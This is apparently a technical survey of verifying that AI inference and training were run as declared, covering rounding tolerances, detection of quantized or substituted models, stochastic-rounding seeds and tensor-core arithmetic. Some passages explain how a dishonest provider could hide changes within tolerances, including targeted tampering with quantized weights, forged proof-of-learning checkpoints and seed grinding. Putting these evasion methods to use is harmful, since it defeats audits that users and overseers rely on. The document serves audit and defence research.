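Measured thresholds don't have this problem, because they need no theory of rounding. However, TAO's percentile rule relies on differences varying smoothly in size, as they do in FP32. In bfloat16, most differences are zero and the rest are whole steps between representable values.

Suppose two GPUs compute a single matrix product from identical inputs. As in the earlier examples, the results lie between 1 and 2, and one stored value in 8,192 differs. The difference is zero at every percentile up to the 99th, and its maximum is one step, 0.0078. Tripling these differences to set the thresholds still gives zero at every percentile up to the 99th, and three steps at the maximum.

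A dishonest prover could exploit these thresholds. About 122 of a million values differ between honest runs, but the thresholds allow almost 10,000 to differ by three steps each. The mean discrepancy could therefore be almost 250 times the honest one.

The same rule can also flag an honest prover. Suppose 0.9% of values differed during calibration and 1.1% differ on a new input. The 99th percentile of the differences rises from zero to a whole step, and the verifier rejects the run. The safety factor of three cannot prevent this because it multiplies a calibrated tolerance of zero.

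The factor of three multiplies the size of a difference, which in bfloat16 depends almost entirely on the format. What varies between GPUs and inputs is how often values differ, so the safety margin belongs on the share of values that differ. In a vector of 4,096 such values, honest GPUs produce half a flip on average. A verifier who allows five flips of one step each would falsely object about once in 70,000 vectors, if flips are independent. TAO's percentiles would allow 40 changes of up to three steps. (If the two runs round stochastically with independent bits, a third of the values differ and a limit on flips is useless.)

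Calibration should also measure the same error as the final check. As Yao and colleagues describe it, calibration compares operator outputs from whole runs, which include differences passed on from earlier operators. The final check reruns one operator from agreed inputs, so only that operator's rounding remains. This mismatch hardly matters in FP32, where the average difference stayed between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at every depth. In bfloat16, whole runs can differ in most values after a few layers, while a single product computed from identical inputs differs in very few. Thresholds from whole runs would let a dishonest prover hide changes as large as the accumulated noise at every operator. A bfloat16 version should therefore calibrate each operator from identical inputs.

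In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) limit how often values may differ. They compared hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B computed on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090, in samples of 64 to 3,584 values. In honest runs, at most 4.7% of values had different exponents. When the prover secretly used a 4-bit version of the model, 16–19% did.

The stricter limit of 5% separates the two cases but leaves little room for honest differences in small samples. In the sample of 64, three exponents differed between the honest runs, and a fourth would have exceeded the limit. The comparison covers one model and one pair of devices, so the limit may need to be higher for other models or devices.

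### What the inference checks can separate

A verifier who only wants to catch cheaper substitutes can combine weak evidence from many tokens. *DiFR* does this for sampled text. The sampler adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover and verifier share a sampling seed, they add the same random numbers and choose the same token more than 98% of the time. The score for each token is the gap in total between the verifier's choice and the prover's, which is zero when they agree.

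The verifier caps the most extreme scores, then averages the scores over a batch. The paper measures detection by AUC, the probability that a dishonest batch scores higher than an honest one. For 4-bit quantization, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. A stricter AUC counts only false-alarm rates below 1%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three tested, this stricter AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000.

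Smaller deviations take more tokens to detect. When the prover stored its cache of earlier tokens in FP8, the stricter AUC was 0.72 at 1,000 tokens and reached 1.000 only at 10,000. Comparing compressed activations instead of tokens reduced the number needed to about 16, because activations can differ even when the chosen token is the same.

These results depend on which runs count as honest. The table gives the 99th percentile of the token scores when the verifier uses an H200 GPU and the vLLM inference engine.

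| Prover's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, H200, vLLM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest, A100, vLLM | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Honest, H200, HuggingFace software | 0.00 | 2.26 |
| Model quantized to FP8 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| FP8 cache | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Model quantized to 4 bits | 1.04 | 1.35 |

For Llama, which has no experts, every honest run scores below every quantized one. For Qwen, changing the GPU in an honest run moves this percentile further than quantizing the model to FP8 does, and changing the software moves it further than 4-bit quantization does. The main results for Qwen therefore leave out the HuggingFace runs, since a verifier who had to accept them would need a much looser tolerance.

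*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the prover's logits with an FP32 reference instead of a second run in the same format. The reference uses the prover's choices of tokens and experts, even where it would have chosen differently, so one different choice does not make the rest of the computation diverge. For each choice, the paper measures the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is the largest difference in the probability of any group of options. The table shows how often this distance exceeded 0.1.

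| Model | Honest BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | – |

A single request is too short for an auditor to use this difference reliably. At an estimated false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, Guo and colleagues detected only 1.3–10.3% of FP8 requests. They make up for this with random audits. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and the auditor detects 1% of the cheating requests it checks and tolerates three alarms a day. With 3,000 audits a day, the auditor would catch the provider on about 35% of days, and almost certainly within a month. Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate with a statistical fit to the tail of the honest data, because a few thousand requests are too few to observe such rare events.

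### If FP8 is the declared format

Both studies treat BF16 as honest and FP8 as a deviation. But some providers advertise that they use FP8, and *DiFR* includes a small test of one such provider. When the verifier replayed the provider's answers in BF16, the score was close to that of the researchers' own FP8 runs. The answers would have failed a tolerance calibrated on BF16, even though the provider was doing what it advertised.

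A verifier who keeps a high-precision reference also measures the prover's quantization error, so even an honest FP8 prover uses up much of the tolerance. For LLaMA3-70B, the background rate of large differences rises from 0.017% to 1.7%. A substituted 8-billion-parameter model, at 11%, would still stand out, but its rate would be six or seven times the background rate instead of about 650 times. The 4-bit runs in *DiFR* also score three to four times as high as the FP8 runs. An undeclared FP8 cache would be much harder to notice, because it adds an error about as large as the one the verifier must already accept.

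The verifier could also run the model in FP8, with the same rule for scale factors. On the same type of GPU with the same software, the discrepancy can be zero, which makes even a small deviation visible. On different hardware, this benefit may disappear after a few layers. At first the two runs are close, so they round most values the same way and share most of their quantization error. In the simplified model of successive layers, their difference grows to about one FP8 step, and their rounding errors become almost independent. Each rounding then contributes s²/6 to the mean square difference between the two runs, compared with s²/12 between one run and exact arithmetic. A second FP8 run would therefore be a noisier reference than a high-precision run, with a root-mean-square difference up to about 1.4 times as large.

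No one appears to have measured whether FP8 runs on different GPUs reach this point. Until someone does, a verifier on different hardware should expect to catch model substitution and 4-bit quantization, but not small changes to individual values.

### What a prover can hide within a tolerance

Random noise and deliberate changes of the same size can have very different effects. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured this on quantized model files, which many people download instead of the original weights. Publishers usually make these files with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and anyone with the same inputs can try to rebuild them.

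Liu and Tsai rebuilt a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in four formats on an ARM computer and an x86 computer. Each machine's program produced identical files every time, but with default settings the files for three of the four formats differed between the machines. The ARM version fused multiplications with additions, which changed the rounding while the program searched for the best scale for each block of weights. When two scales were nearly tied, the search could then choose a different one.

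In the 4-bit format, these honest differences affected 0.22% of the weights and typically moved them by 1.4% of the weights' standard deviation. Changing a stored 4-bit value by one step typically moves a weight by 27% of the standard deviation, about 20 times as far. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 10% of the standard deviation.

When the verifier knew which two program versions it was comparing, it could reliably detect tampering with 0.02% of the weights. When it had to allow for five different pairs of versions, the smallest detectable amount rose to about 0.2%. This would let a dishonest publisher change about 2 million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights by one step each without being detected. Each additional environment that a verifier accepts as honest can widen the tolerance and let more tampering go undetected.

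Far fewer than two million changes can do harm if they are targeted, although two million random changes of one step may do little. Liu and Tsai altered the stored values for a single token and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change stayed below the 10% threshold, and none of their three statistics detected the attack. It worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

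Liu and Tsai conclude that the verifier should rebuild the file exactly instead of relying on a tolerance. This is easy here, because turning off fused operations made each of the four formats produce the same file on both machines. Perplexity was 10.750 with fused operations off and 10.744 with them on, a difference within the measurement error. The publisher also has to supply the statistics that guide the choice of scales. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for another model, the values differed by a median of 0.0055%, which was enough to change 141 of 335 weight tensors.

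Training gives a dishonest prover more freedom, because the prover also supplies the data and the settings. In 2022, attackers forged proofs for the original proof-of-learning scheme. They started with a finished model, invented the checkpoints that supposedly led to it, and made small changes to the training data until each replayed step came within the tolerance of the next checkpoint. A later attack used such a low learning rate that neighbouring checkpoints were always within the tolerance, regardless of what happened in training.

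Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance the weights moved, which blocks the second attack but not the first. Blocking the first requires the prover to commit to the data before training and the verifier to check that the committed data is what the two sides agreed on.

### Estimating the noise with one machine

TAO's calibration needs every type of GPU that a prover might use. A verifier with a single machine could instead perturb its own computation and measure how much the result changes.

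*DiFR* suggests using a deliberate deviation, such as an FP8 cache, to set the limit of acceptable noise. This is simple, but the verifier can then no longer detect that deviation, and the limit may not match the honest noise. For Llama, honest runs stay well below the FP8 cache's 99th percentile of 0.24. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest A100 run reaches 0.61 and the FP8 cache only 0.52, so a limit based on that percentile would reject an honest prover.

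Another approach is to make rounding random. In *Fuzzy PyTorch*, Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026) modify PyTorch so that every basic operation rounds stochastically. Repeating a run, usually ten times or more, shows how sensitive the output is to rounding. In a speech classifier, the final accuracy hardly changed, but the probabilities behind it agreed to only about four significant digits. Their tool is 5 to 60 times faster than the earlier tool Verrou, but it works only on CPUs. They tested it in FP32 on models with up to 341 million parameters.

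The spread between runs with injected noise estimates rounding sensitivity and can be much larger than the honest discrepancy. When Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues repeated a brain-scan model without injected noise, the outputs matched perfectly. With injected noise, the overlap between outputs fell as low as about 0.9985 for some brain regions, where 1 is a perfect match. A verifier that used this spread to set its tolerance would allow for noise that does not occur when its hardware and software match the prover's. Their faster method, up-down rounding, overstates the noise further because it moves every result up or down by one step, even when the result was exact.

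In bfloat16, the overestimate depends on where the verifier adds noise. If it rounds stored results stochastically, its runs will differ as often as two runs with independent random bits, which can be thousands of times more often than two GPUs that round to nearest. The verifier should instead disturb only the FP32 additions and then round each finished result to nearest, as both GPUs do. This imitates a different order of addition without adding noise to the rounding step.

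Even then, the estimate could be too low. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues had to exclude exponentials and logarithms from noise injection because the noise caused large errors in them, but real GPUs can compute these functions differently. A verifier can check the estimate against measured differences between at least two types of GPU before using it for a third.

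## What committing a rounding seed requires

Limits on rounding flips stop working when two runs round stochastically with independent random bits, because the runs disagree too often. A verifier could therefore demand the prover's seed and regenerate the same bits. The argument for this demand assumes that the run rounds stochastically, that unknown random bits cause more disagreement than other honest noise, that a prover can hide tampering in that disagreement, and that revealing a seed is only a small burden.

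### Whether the run rounds stochastically

Inference should rarely meet the first premise, because Google Cloud advises developers to round stochastically only in training and to keep round-to-nearest for inference. Many training runs do not meet it either. NVIDIA's NVFP4 software rounds only gradients stochastically, and one setting turns this off. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that FP8 training with fine-grained scales can preserve small gradients under ordinary rounding, and that some 4-bit recipes also use round-to-nearest.

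A prover can also round stochastically without having chosen to. On Amazon's Trainium chips, AWS turns stochastic rounding on by default in a bfloat16 mode of its PyTorch software. AWS also documents a runtime setting that applies stochastic rounding to every internal conversion from FP32 to a smaller format, and a separate setting for the seed. The prover therefore has to look up the rounding mode and declare it. The verifier should demand the seed as well, because a dishonest prover could otherwise claim stochastic rounding just to get a looser tolerance.

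### How much disagreement a seed removes

A shared seed removes the discrepancy between two honest runs if the verifier's hardware repeats the prover's results exactly. On a different GPU, most of that benefit disappears after many roundings, so a verifier who replays 50 training steps may gain little from the seed.

### Averaging the noise away

The third premise still holds if a verifier replays a segment many times with fresh random bits and averages the results. Stochastic rounding is correct on average, so averaging reduces the noise in the replays, but the prover's own run contains only one draw, and its noise can still hide tampering. If each run's noise has variance σ², the difference between the prover's result and one replay has variance 2σ². Against the average of m replays, the variance is σ²(1 + 1/m). Even unlimited replays shrink the typical difference by a factor of only about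 1.4 compared with a single replay.

Averaging over weights works much better, provided the verifier knows what to look for. Suppose the prover used a learning rate 1% too low, which makes every update 1% too short. The verifier can measure how far the discrepancy points against the direction of the update. It should take that direction from a second replay, because otherwise the first replay's noise would appear in both the discrepancy and the direction. For a billion weights with independent noise as large as the updates, the shortfall would be about 160 standard deviations. Skipped steps, or a wrong setting used throughout the run, also have effects spread across many weights.

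A verifier who does not know the direction can only compare the total size of the discrepancy with its expected size. If calibration gives the expected squared size to within 1%, a prover could shift 20 million of the billion weights by one standard deviation each, in directions of its choice, and stay within the margin without making any single weight look unusual.

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show a similar divide, although they concern training in general and not rounding noise. Besides replaying segments, their verifier examines statistics that the prover records at every step. One of them, the effective signal, is

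η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

where ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ is now their standard deviation. If an attacker flips the signs of a share s of the entries, the mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s, and η falls roughly as (1 − 2s)². Flipping a tenth of the signs leaves 64% of the signal and flipping a quarter leaves 25%, so this check catches strong attacks and misses weak ones.

Only re-execution caught fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics. These runs scored no more suspicious than honest runs on any statistical detector tested. A further check looks for steps that repeat the statistics from one pass through the data earlier, but a forger can evade it by adding noise about as large as the ordinary variation between steps.

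Averaging is also weak against backdoors. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant one with only a few data points, so probabilistic checks may miss it. The third premise therefore holds for small, targeted changes and for invented records, but not for tampering that pushes many weights or steps in the same direction.

### The price of a seed

A seed takes up a few bytes. If the prover wants to keep it secret until the audit, it can publish a hash, but it should hash the seed together with a long random string. Otherwise, anyone could recover a 32-bit seed by hashing all 4.3 billion possibilities. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for choosing training data. A public seed and the step number fully determine the public samples, while a secret value determines the private ones and is used in a cryptographic proof without being revealed.

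Producing the random bits is the slow part. Wang and colleagues measured this on Google's TPU v5p, whose units for general arithmetic are much slower than its matrix units. With a separate random number for every gradient element, one feed-forward block in 8-bit integer arithmetic ran at 0.58 times the speed of bfloat16 in their smaller models. A prover has to generate these bits whether or not it reveals the seed, so the slowdown is a drawback of stochastic rounding more than of committing.

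To save time, the method gives all the channels of a token one shared random number and then corrects for the common error this causes. Whole training steps ran 1.24 to 1.32 times as fast as in bfloat16 and 1.11 times as fast as with separate random numbers. A verifier without the seed would see disagreements in groups, because the values of a token tend to round the same way. As with block scales, it should count disagreements by token, not by individual value.

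### Why the same seed can give different bits

Knowing the seed does not guarantee the same random bits. Donaghy and colleagues report that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed, because each platform has its own generator. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, thousands of parallel lanes draw the numbers, and which lane draws which number depends on how the software divides the work.

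Suppose a generator produces 0.36, 0.11, 0.89 and 0.68, in that order, and the software has to round four copies of 2.4 to whole numbers. Fitzgibbon (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding*, writes the rule as

rounded value = ⌊x + r⌋

where r is the random number and the brackets mean rounding down. One lane working through the copies in order gets 2, 2, 3 and 3. Now suppose two lanes take two copies each and draw numbers in turn. The second copy receives 0.89 and the third receives 0.11, so the results are 2, 3, 2 and 3. The seed and the random numbers are the same, but half of the results differ.

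A generator of this kind also has an internal state that changes with every draw. A verifier who starts in the middle of a run needs the state at that point, not just the original seed. *The Fourth State* (2025) notes that reproducing any run that uses stochastic rounding requires recording every random choice or saving the generator's state in the checkpoints.

### Counter-based generators

A counter-based generator avoids both problems by computing each random number directly from the seed and the position of the value that will use it. It works in four steps:

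1. The software turns the seed into a key.
2. It writes the value's position as a counter, made up of the training step, the tensor and the element within the tensor.
3. It mixes the key and the counter through many rounds of integer operations, so that neighbouring counters give unrelated results.
4. It takes as many bits as it needs from the result and uses them to round that value.

No earlier draw affects the result, so any machine can compute the random number for any value at any time.

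A toy version writes the seed, step, tensor and element side by side as one number, squares it, and takes the remainder after division by 97. Dividing that remainder by 97 gives r. With seed 7, step 12, tensor 3 and element 5, the number is 71235, the remainder is 11, and r is about 0.11.

| Element | Combined number | r | 2.4 + r | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71234 | 0.36 | 2.76 | 2 |
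| 5 | 71235 | 0.11 | 2.51 | 2 |
| 6 | 71236 | 0.89 | 3.29 | 3 |
| 7 | 71237 | 0.68 | 3.08 | 3 |

Two lanes can now divide these elements in any way, or compute them in reverse order, and element 5 still gets 0.11. Squaring is far too simple for real use, where common choices are Philox and Threefry. Threefry is the default in JAX, Google's machine-learning framework. Wang and colleagues used a version of Threefry that gives bitwise-identical random numbers under several ways of splitting a model across chips.

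The position must be the value's place in the whole computation. If each GPU numbers the elements of its own piece from zero, the bits again depend on how many GPUs share the work. The counter must also be large enough to number every element. A batch of 4 million tokens with 4,096 channels has about 16 billion elements, almost four times as many as a 32-bit counter can handle.

Leaving out part of the position can cause subtler problems, such as reusing random bits. The description of *fp4 train*, a published program for 4-bit training, lists the seed, the step and an index as inputs to its generator. If two tensors used the same seed and the same range of indices, they would receive the same bits at every step, which can bias their product. Software also often rounds one gradient twice, once for each matrix product in the backward pass. If the two copies use different bits, the counter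 must distinguish them.

### How chips use the bits

Rounding hardware differs in where it gets its random bits and how many it uses. El Arar and colleagues compiled the published specifications. Graphcore's chips generate the bits themselves, while on NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 GPUs, software must supply a 32-bit integer with each conversion instruction. The table gives the number of random bits each conversion from FP32 uses.

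| Converted to | Graphcore | NVIDIA Blackwell | AMD MI300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 13–24 | 13 | – |
| bfloat16 | – | 16 | – |
| FP8 E4M3 | – | Up to 16 | 20 |
| FP8 E5M2 | – | Up to 16 | 21 |

Software supplies the random bits on both Blackwell and the MI300, so a prover and a verifier could feed both chips the same counter-based stream. El Arar and colleagues warn that the results might still differ because the chips use different numbers of random bits.

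How often the two chips would round differently depends on which bits of the 32-bit random integer each one uses. Converting a normal FP32 number to E4M3 removes 20 bits. If Blackwell adds 16 random bits that match the highest 16 of AMD's 20, the chips disagree only when the last four bits decide the outcome, or about once in 140,000 values. But if the chips take their bits from different parts of the integer, their random numbers can be unrelated, and the chips then disagree on a third of the values. For some Blackwell instructions that convert four values at once, NVIDIA's documentation does not explain how the chip divides the integer among the values, so a verifier would have to find out by experiment.

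Software libraries handle the seed differently too. In Graphcore's *Half-precision floating point and stochastic rounding*, one global seed initialises the hardware generator for rounding and TensorFlow's other random operations. UXL Foundation's *Rounding Mode* describes the oneDNN library, which takes the rounding seed as an argument of each operation. oneDNN's design is easier to audit because the prover can log which seed each operation received.

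### Three rounding rules in the draft standard

Even two chips that receive the same number of random bits can apply different rules to them. IEEE (2026) defines three variants of stochastic rounding in the interim report of P3109, its working group on number formats for machine learning. Let q again be a value's fractional position between its neighbours, N the number of random bits, and R the integer they form, from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. The value rounds away from zero under these conditions:

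- StochasticA: ⌊2ᴺq⌋ + R ≥ 2ᴺ
- StochasticB: ⌊2ᴺ⁺¹q⌋ + 2R + 1 ≥ 2ᴺ⁺¹
- StochasticC: 2ᴺq rounded to the nearest integer, with ties to even, plus R ≥ 2ᴺ

With two random bits, R can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The table shows what happens to two values between 2 and 3.

| Variant | R that rounds 2.4 up | Average result for 2.4 | R that rounds 2.625 up | Average result for 2.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticA | 3 | 2.25 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
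| StochasticB | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.75 |
| StochasticC | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |

StochasticA is the simplest, but its results are biased towards zero. For values spread evenly between two neighbours, it disagrees with StochasticB with probability 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾, which is one value in eight with two random bits and one in 131,072 with 16. With 16 bits, assuming the wrong variant therefore causes as many disagreements as the hardware did in the earlier FP8 example. But these disagreements are all in the same direction, so they add up over a run instead of cancelling. StochasticB and StochasticC differ only when 2ᴺq is exactly halfway between two integers, as it is for 2.625.

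The choice of rule can determine whether training works. In *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025) trained small language models with weights in an 8-bit format and three random bits per rounding. Training diverged under the rule that became StochasticA and converged under the other two. A declaration of "stochastic rounding with three random bits" would fit both the runs that diverged and the runs that converged.

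P3109's stochastic modes take the random bits as an explicit input (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026, *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*). This helps verifiers because rounding becomes an ordinary function of the value and the bits, which anyone can recompute. However, the interim report does not specify how many bits to use or how to generate them, and a chip can conform to it without offering any stochastic mode.

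### Random bits taken from the data

Some designs need no seed. El Arar and colleagues describe a proposal from Huawei that uses the 14 lowest bits of an FP32 number as the random bits for rounding that number to three significand bits. Mellanox filed a patent on computing random-looking bits from the data with simple logic gates.

If two runs have identical inputs, such a scheme gives identical results with nothing to commit. If the inputs differ slightly, it does much worse than a shared seed, because the difference also changes the random bits. In the earlier examples, values between 1 and 2 differ by 2⁻²⁰ between the runs. With a shared seed, one value in 262,144 would round differently to three significand bits. If Huawei's scheme adds the 14 bits in their original order, the difference moves the random number by 2⁻¹¹, and about one value in 1,024 rounds differently, 256 times as many.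 If the scheme scrambles the bits first, the random numbers could be unrelated, and a third of the values could round differently.

A dishonest prover could also exploit the scheme. Those 14 bits make up at most 0.2% of the number's value, so a change no larger than that lets the prover choose the random number and steer the rounding. A verifier on identical hardware would notice the change, but one that tolerates small differences might not.

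A patent filing from NVIDIA instead describes seeding separate generators with the position of a block or layer, which leaves the prover no seed to choose. But unless the seed also changed with the training step, each weight would get the same random number at every step, and small updates could keep being rounded away, as they are with round-to-nearest.

### What to commit besides the seed

Before training starts, the prover needs to commit to:

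- the generator, including its version and number of mixing rounds;
- the rule that turns a value's position into a counter;
- the number of random bits per value, the part of the generated word they come from, and any sharing between values;
- the rounding rule, such as StochasticA or StochasticB;
- the conversions that round stochastically, including those that a default setting turned on;
- the seeds for other random choices, such as the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

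If any random number generator has an internal state, every checkpoint must include it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does this for the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model in bfloat16. Its checkpoints bind together the trainable weights, the optimizer's state, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the states of the CPU and GPU random number generators. The replay in *OVIG* (2026) also fixes everything except the device, including the random seeds and the batch schedule, so its tolerance covers only hardware differences.

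Small oversights can undo this work. Donaghy and colleagues order their training data with generators seeded partly by the names of the data sources. They hash each name with SHA-256 because Python's built-in string hash changes from one process to the next. With the built-in hash, a verifier running the same program would have trained on different data from the start.

Some omissions are easy to repair. NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe uses the same list of 16 random signs in every layer throughout training. If the prover lost the list, the verifier could recover it by trying all 65,536 possibilities on one matrix product.

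### Who chooses the seed

Even with a complete record, the verifier cannot tell whether the prover chose the seed fairly. The prover could try many seeds and commit to the one whose result it prefers. The verifier would then replay the run with that seed and find no discrepancy, because every operation followed the declared procedure.

Suppose the prover tries many seeds to push the weights in a particular direction, and the rounding noise along that direction is roughly normal. The best of 1,000 seeds moves the weights by about 3 standard deviations, the best of a million by about 5, and the best of all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds by about 6. The gain grows slowly with the number of seeds, and if one seed covers the whole run, the prover has to repeat the training to test each one.

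Letting the prover choose a new seed for each step would be far more dangerous. Over 10,000 steps, random rounding moves the weights about 100 standard deviations of one step's noise in either direction. A prover who picks the best of 1,000 seeds at every step can move them more than 32,000 standard deviations in a chosen direction. If only the weight update rounds stochastically, each attempt also takes little compute, because the prover can compute the update once and round it 1,000 times. A verifier should therefore require one seed for the whole run and use the counter to vary the rounding between steps. A statistical test for drift in a suspected direction remains useful, because it could catch a bias that an exact replay would reproduce.

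No published study appears to have measured how much harm this kind of selection can do. In Shang's experiments, changing the random bits barely affected the loss, so a prover probably could not improve a model much by searching for a lucky seed. The prover might have more success targeting one narrow behaviour.

Seeds that control more than rounding give the prover more power. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a prover who chooses starting weights close to the finished model, or who reorders or invents data to steer the training. Their remedy is to compute the seed from the training data:

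seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a cryptographic hash, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, ∘ joins the hashes, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the prover picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one data point gives a completely different order, so a prover cannot easily find a second dataset that leads to the same checkpoints.

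The same seed could also supply the rounding bits, but the protection would be weaker. The prover could try seeds until it found one with a mildly favourable rounding pattern, whereas it has no realistic chance of finding one that reproduces a particular order of millions of data points. Choi and colleagues let the prover choose s_rand freely so that it can run several experiments. Removing this freedom would not help much, because the prover could get a new seed by altering a trivial detail of the data.

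The data should be fixed before the seed, even if an outsider chooses the seed. Otherwise, a prover who already knows the starting weights, the data order and the rounding bits can simulate the run and design data to exploit them.

A public random value that appears after the prover has committed to its data and settings solves most of this problem. Nguyen and colleagues use such a value, for example the hash of the next block on a blockchain, to choose which segments to replay. Hashing such a value together with the prover's commitment would give a rounding seed that the prover could not predict. The prover could still abandon an unlucky commitment and post another, but each attempt would take time and leave a record. The ledger Nguyen and colleagues use keeps every proposed run with its verdict, so a verifier could see that a prover had started 40 times.

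The verifier could also choose the seed. This prevents the prover from searching for a favourable one, but the verifier must take part before training begins, and third parties have to trust that the verifier did not favour the prover. To avoid relying on that trust, each side can contribute a random number. The prover publishes a hash of its number, the verifier announces its own, and the seed is a hash of both. Neither side can control the result, though the prover could refuse to continue once it sees the seed.

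The verifier must choose which segments to check using randomness separate from the rounding seed, whoever sets that seed. The prover needs the rounding seed to train, but must not know which segments the verifier will replay until it has committed its checkpoints. If one seed determined both, the prover could train honestly on those segments and invent the rest. In *ReplayAudit*, the verifier draws its random number only after the prover has sealed its records.

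Reinforcement learning makes the order of events harder to enforce, because the model generates its training data as it learns. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol by Choi and colleagues does not apply where the data is not fully known before training. For data that arrives in large batches, Choi and colleagues compute a new seed from each batch. This works as long as a batch has too many possible orders for the prover to search. A rounding seed needs a different safeguard, since even a limited choice of seeds can help the prover. The prover could commit to each batch, then wait for a new public random value before training on it.

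## Higher-precision accumulation and recorded rounding directions

Two machines that share a rounding seed can still disagree if they add in different ways, because their sums differ before rounding. A verifier can require higher-precision accumulation, which shrinks this pre-rounding difference d and makes the machines less likely to round in different directions. The verifier can also ask the prover to record its rounding direction in doubtful cases, then copy those decisions during the replay.

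### Inputs, accumulator and stored output

A matrix product usually involves three precisions, one each for the inputs, the accumulator and the stored result. Rounding the inputs to a small format causes quantization error, but two runs that start from the same rounded inputs share that error. The accumulator's precision largely determines d. The format of the stored result determines the spacing s, and therefore the size of a flip.

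A label such as "FP8" normally describes only the inputs. Two runs can both use FP8 inputs and bfloat16 outputs and still disagree often, because their chips keep different numbers of bits for intermediate results.

### How a tensor core adds products

NVIDIA and AMD do not document how their matrix units add, so researchers work it out by sending carefully chosen numbers through the hardware. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten GPU generations. Their software reproduced the hardware's results bit for bit on more than a million sets of random inputs per instruction.

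A typical NVIDIA instruction adds several products to a running total in five steps:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other terms to line up with that exponent and cuts off all bits beyond a fixed number of fractional places.
4. It adds the shifted terms exactly.
5. It converts the sum to FP32, again by cutting off the extra bits.

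Because the addition is exact, the order of the terms within one instruction doesn't affect the result. The losses come from cutting digits. If a decimal version kept three places, 1 + 0.0006 + 0.0006 would give 1.000, because each small term would be cut to 0.000. With four places, it would give 1.0012, which step 5 might shorten to 1.001.

In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) measured how many fractional bits remain after the shift and how many products each addition includes.

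| GPU | Bits kept, 16-bit inputs | Products per addition | Bits kept, FP8 inputs | Products per addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23 | 4 | – | – |
| A100 | 24 | 8 | – | – |
| L40S | 24 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| H100 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 32 |
| B200 | 25 | 16 | 25 | 32 |

AMD's chips follow different rules, which Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani worked out for three generations in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026). With FP16 inputs, the MI100 adds four products and the running total exactly, then rounds once to nearest. The MI250 adds the products in pairs and rounds after every addition. The MI300X adds eight products and then adds the running total.

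The next table applies these rules to three small sums with FP16 inputs. Each sum starts from a running total of 1, and s is the FP32 spacing just above 1.

| Added to 1 | Exact sum | V100 | A100, L40S | H100, B200 | MI100, MI250, MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two products of s/2 | 1 + s | 1 | 1 + s | 1 + s | 1 + s |
| Four products of s/4 | 1 + s | 1 | 1 | 1 + s | 1 + s |
| One product of 3s/4 | 1 + 0.75s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + s |

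The three AMD chips agree on these sums but differ on some others. If the running total is 3s/4 and the product is 1, the MI100 and MI250 return 1 + s and the MI300X returns 1. With both signs reversed, the MI300X returns −(1 + s), because it rounds the shifted total down instead of towards zero.

The result can even depend on which factors were multiplied to get a product. Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add two products, each equal to 2⁻²³, to 2.25. The sum included the small terms when the core had computed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but not when it had computed it as 1 × 2.25, because the two versions of 2.25 have different exponents when the core shifts the small terms.

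Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make these different units produce the same results. Some pairs of GPUs do match for 16-bit inputs, however. The L40S behaves exactly like the A100, so the mismatch that Badash and colleagues demonstrated between them probably came from the software around the tensor cores. The H100 and B200 also match, so a verifier with either one could reproduce sums that a prover computed on the other, provided that both programs split the work in the same way.

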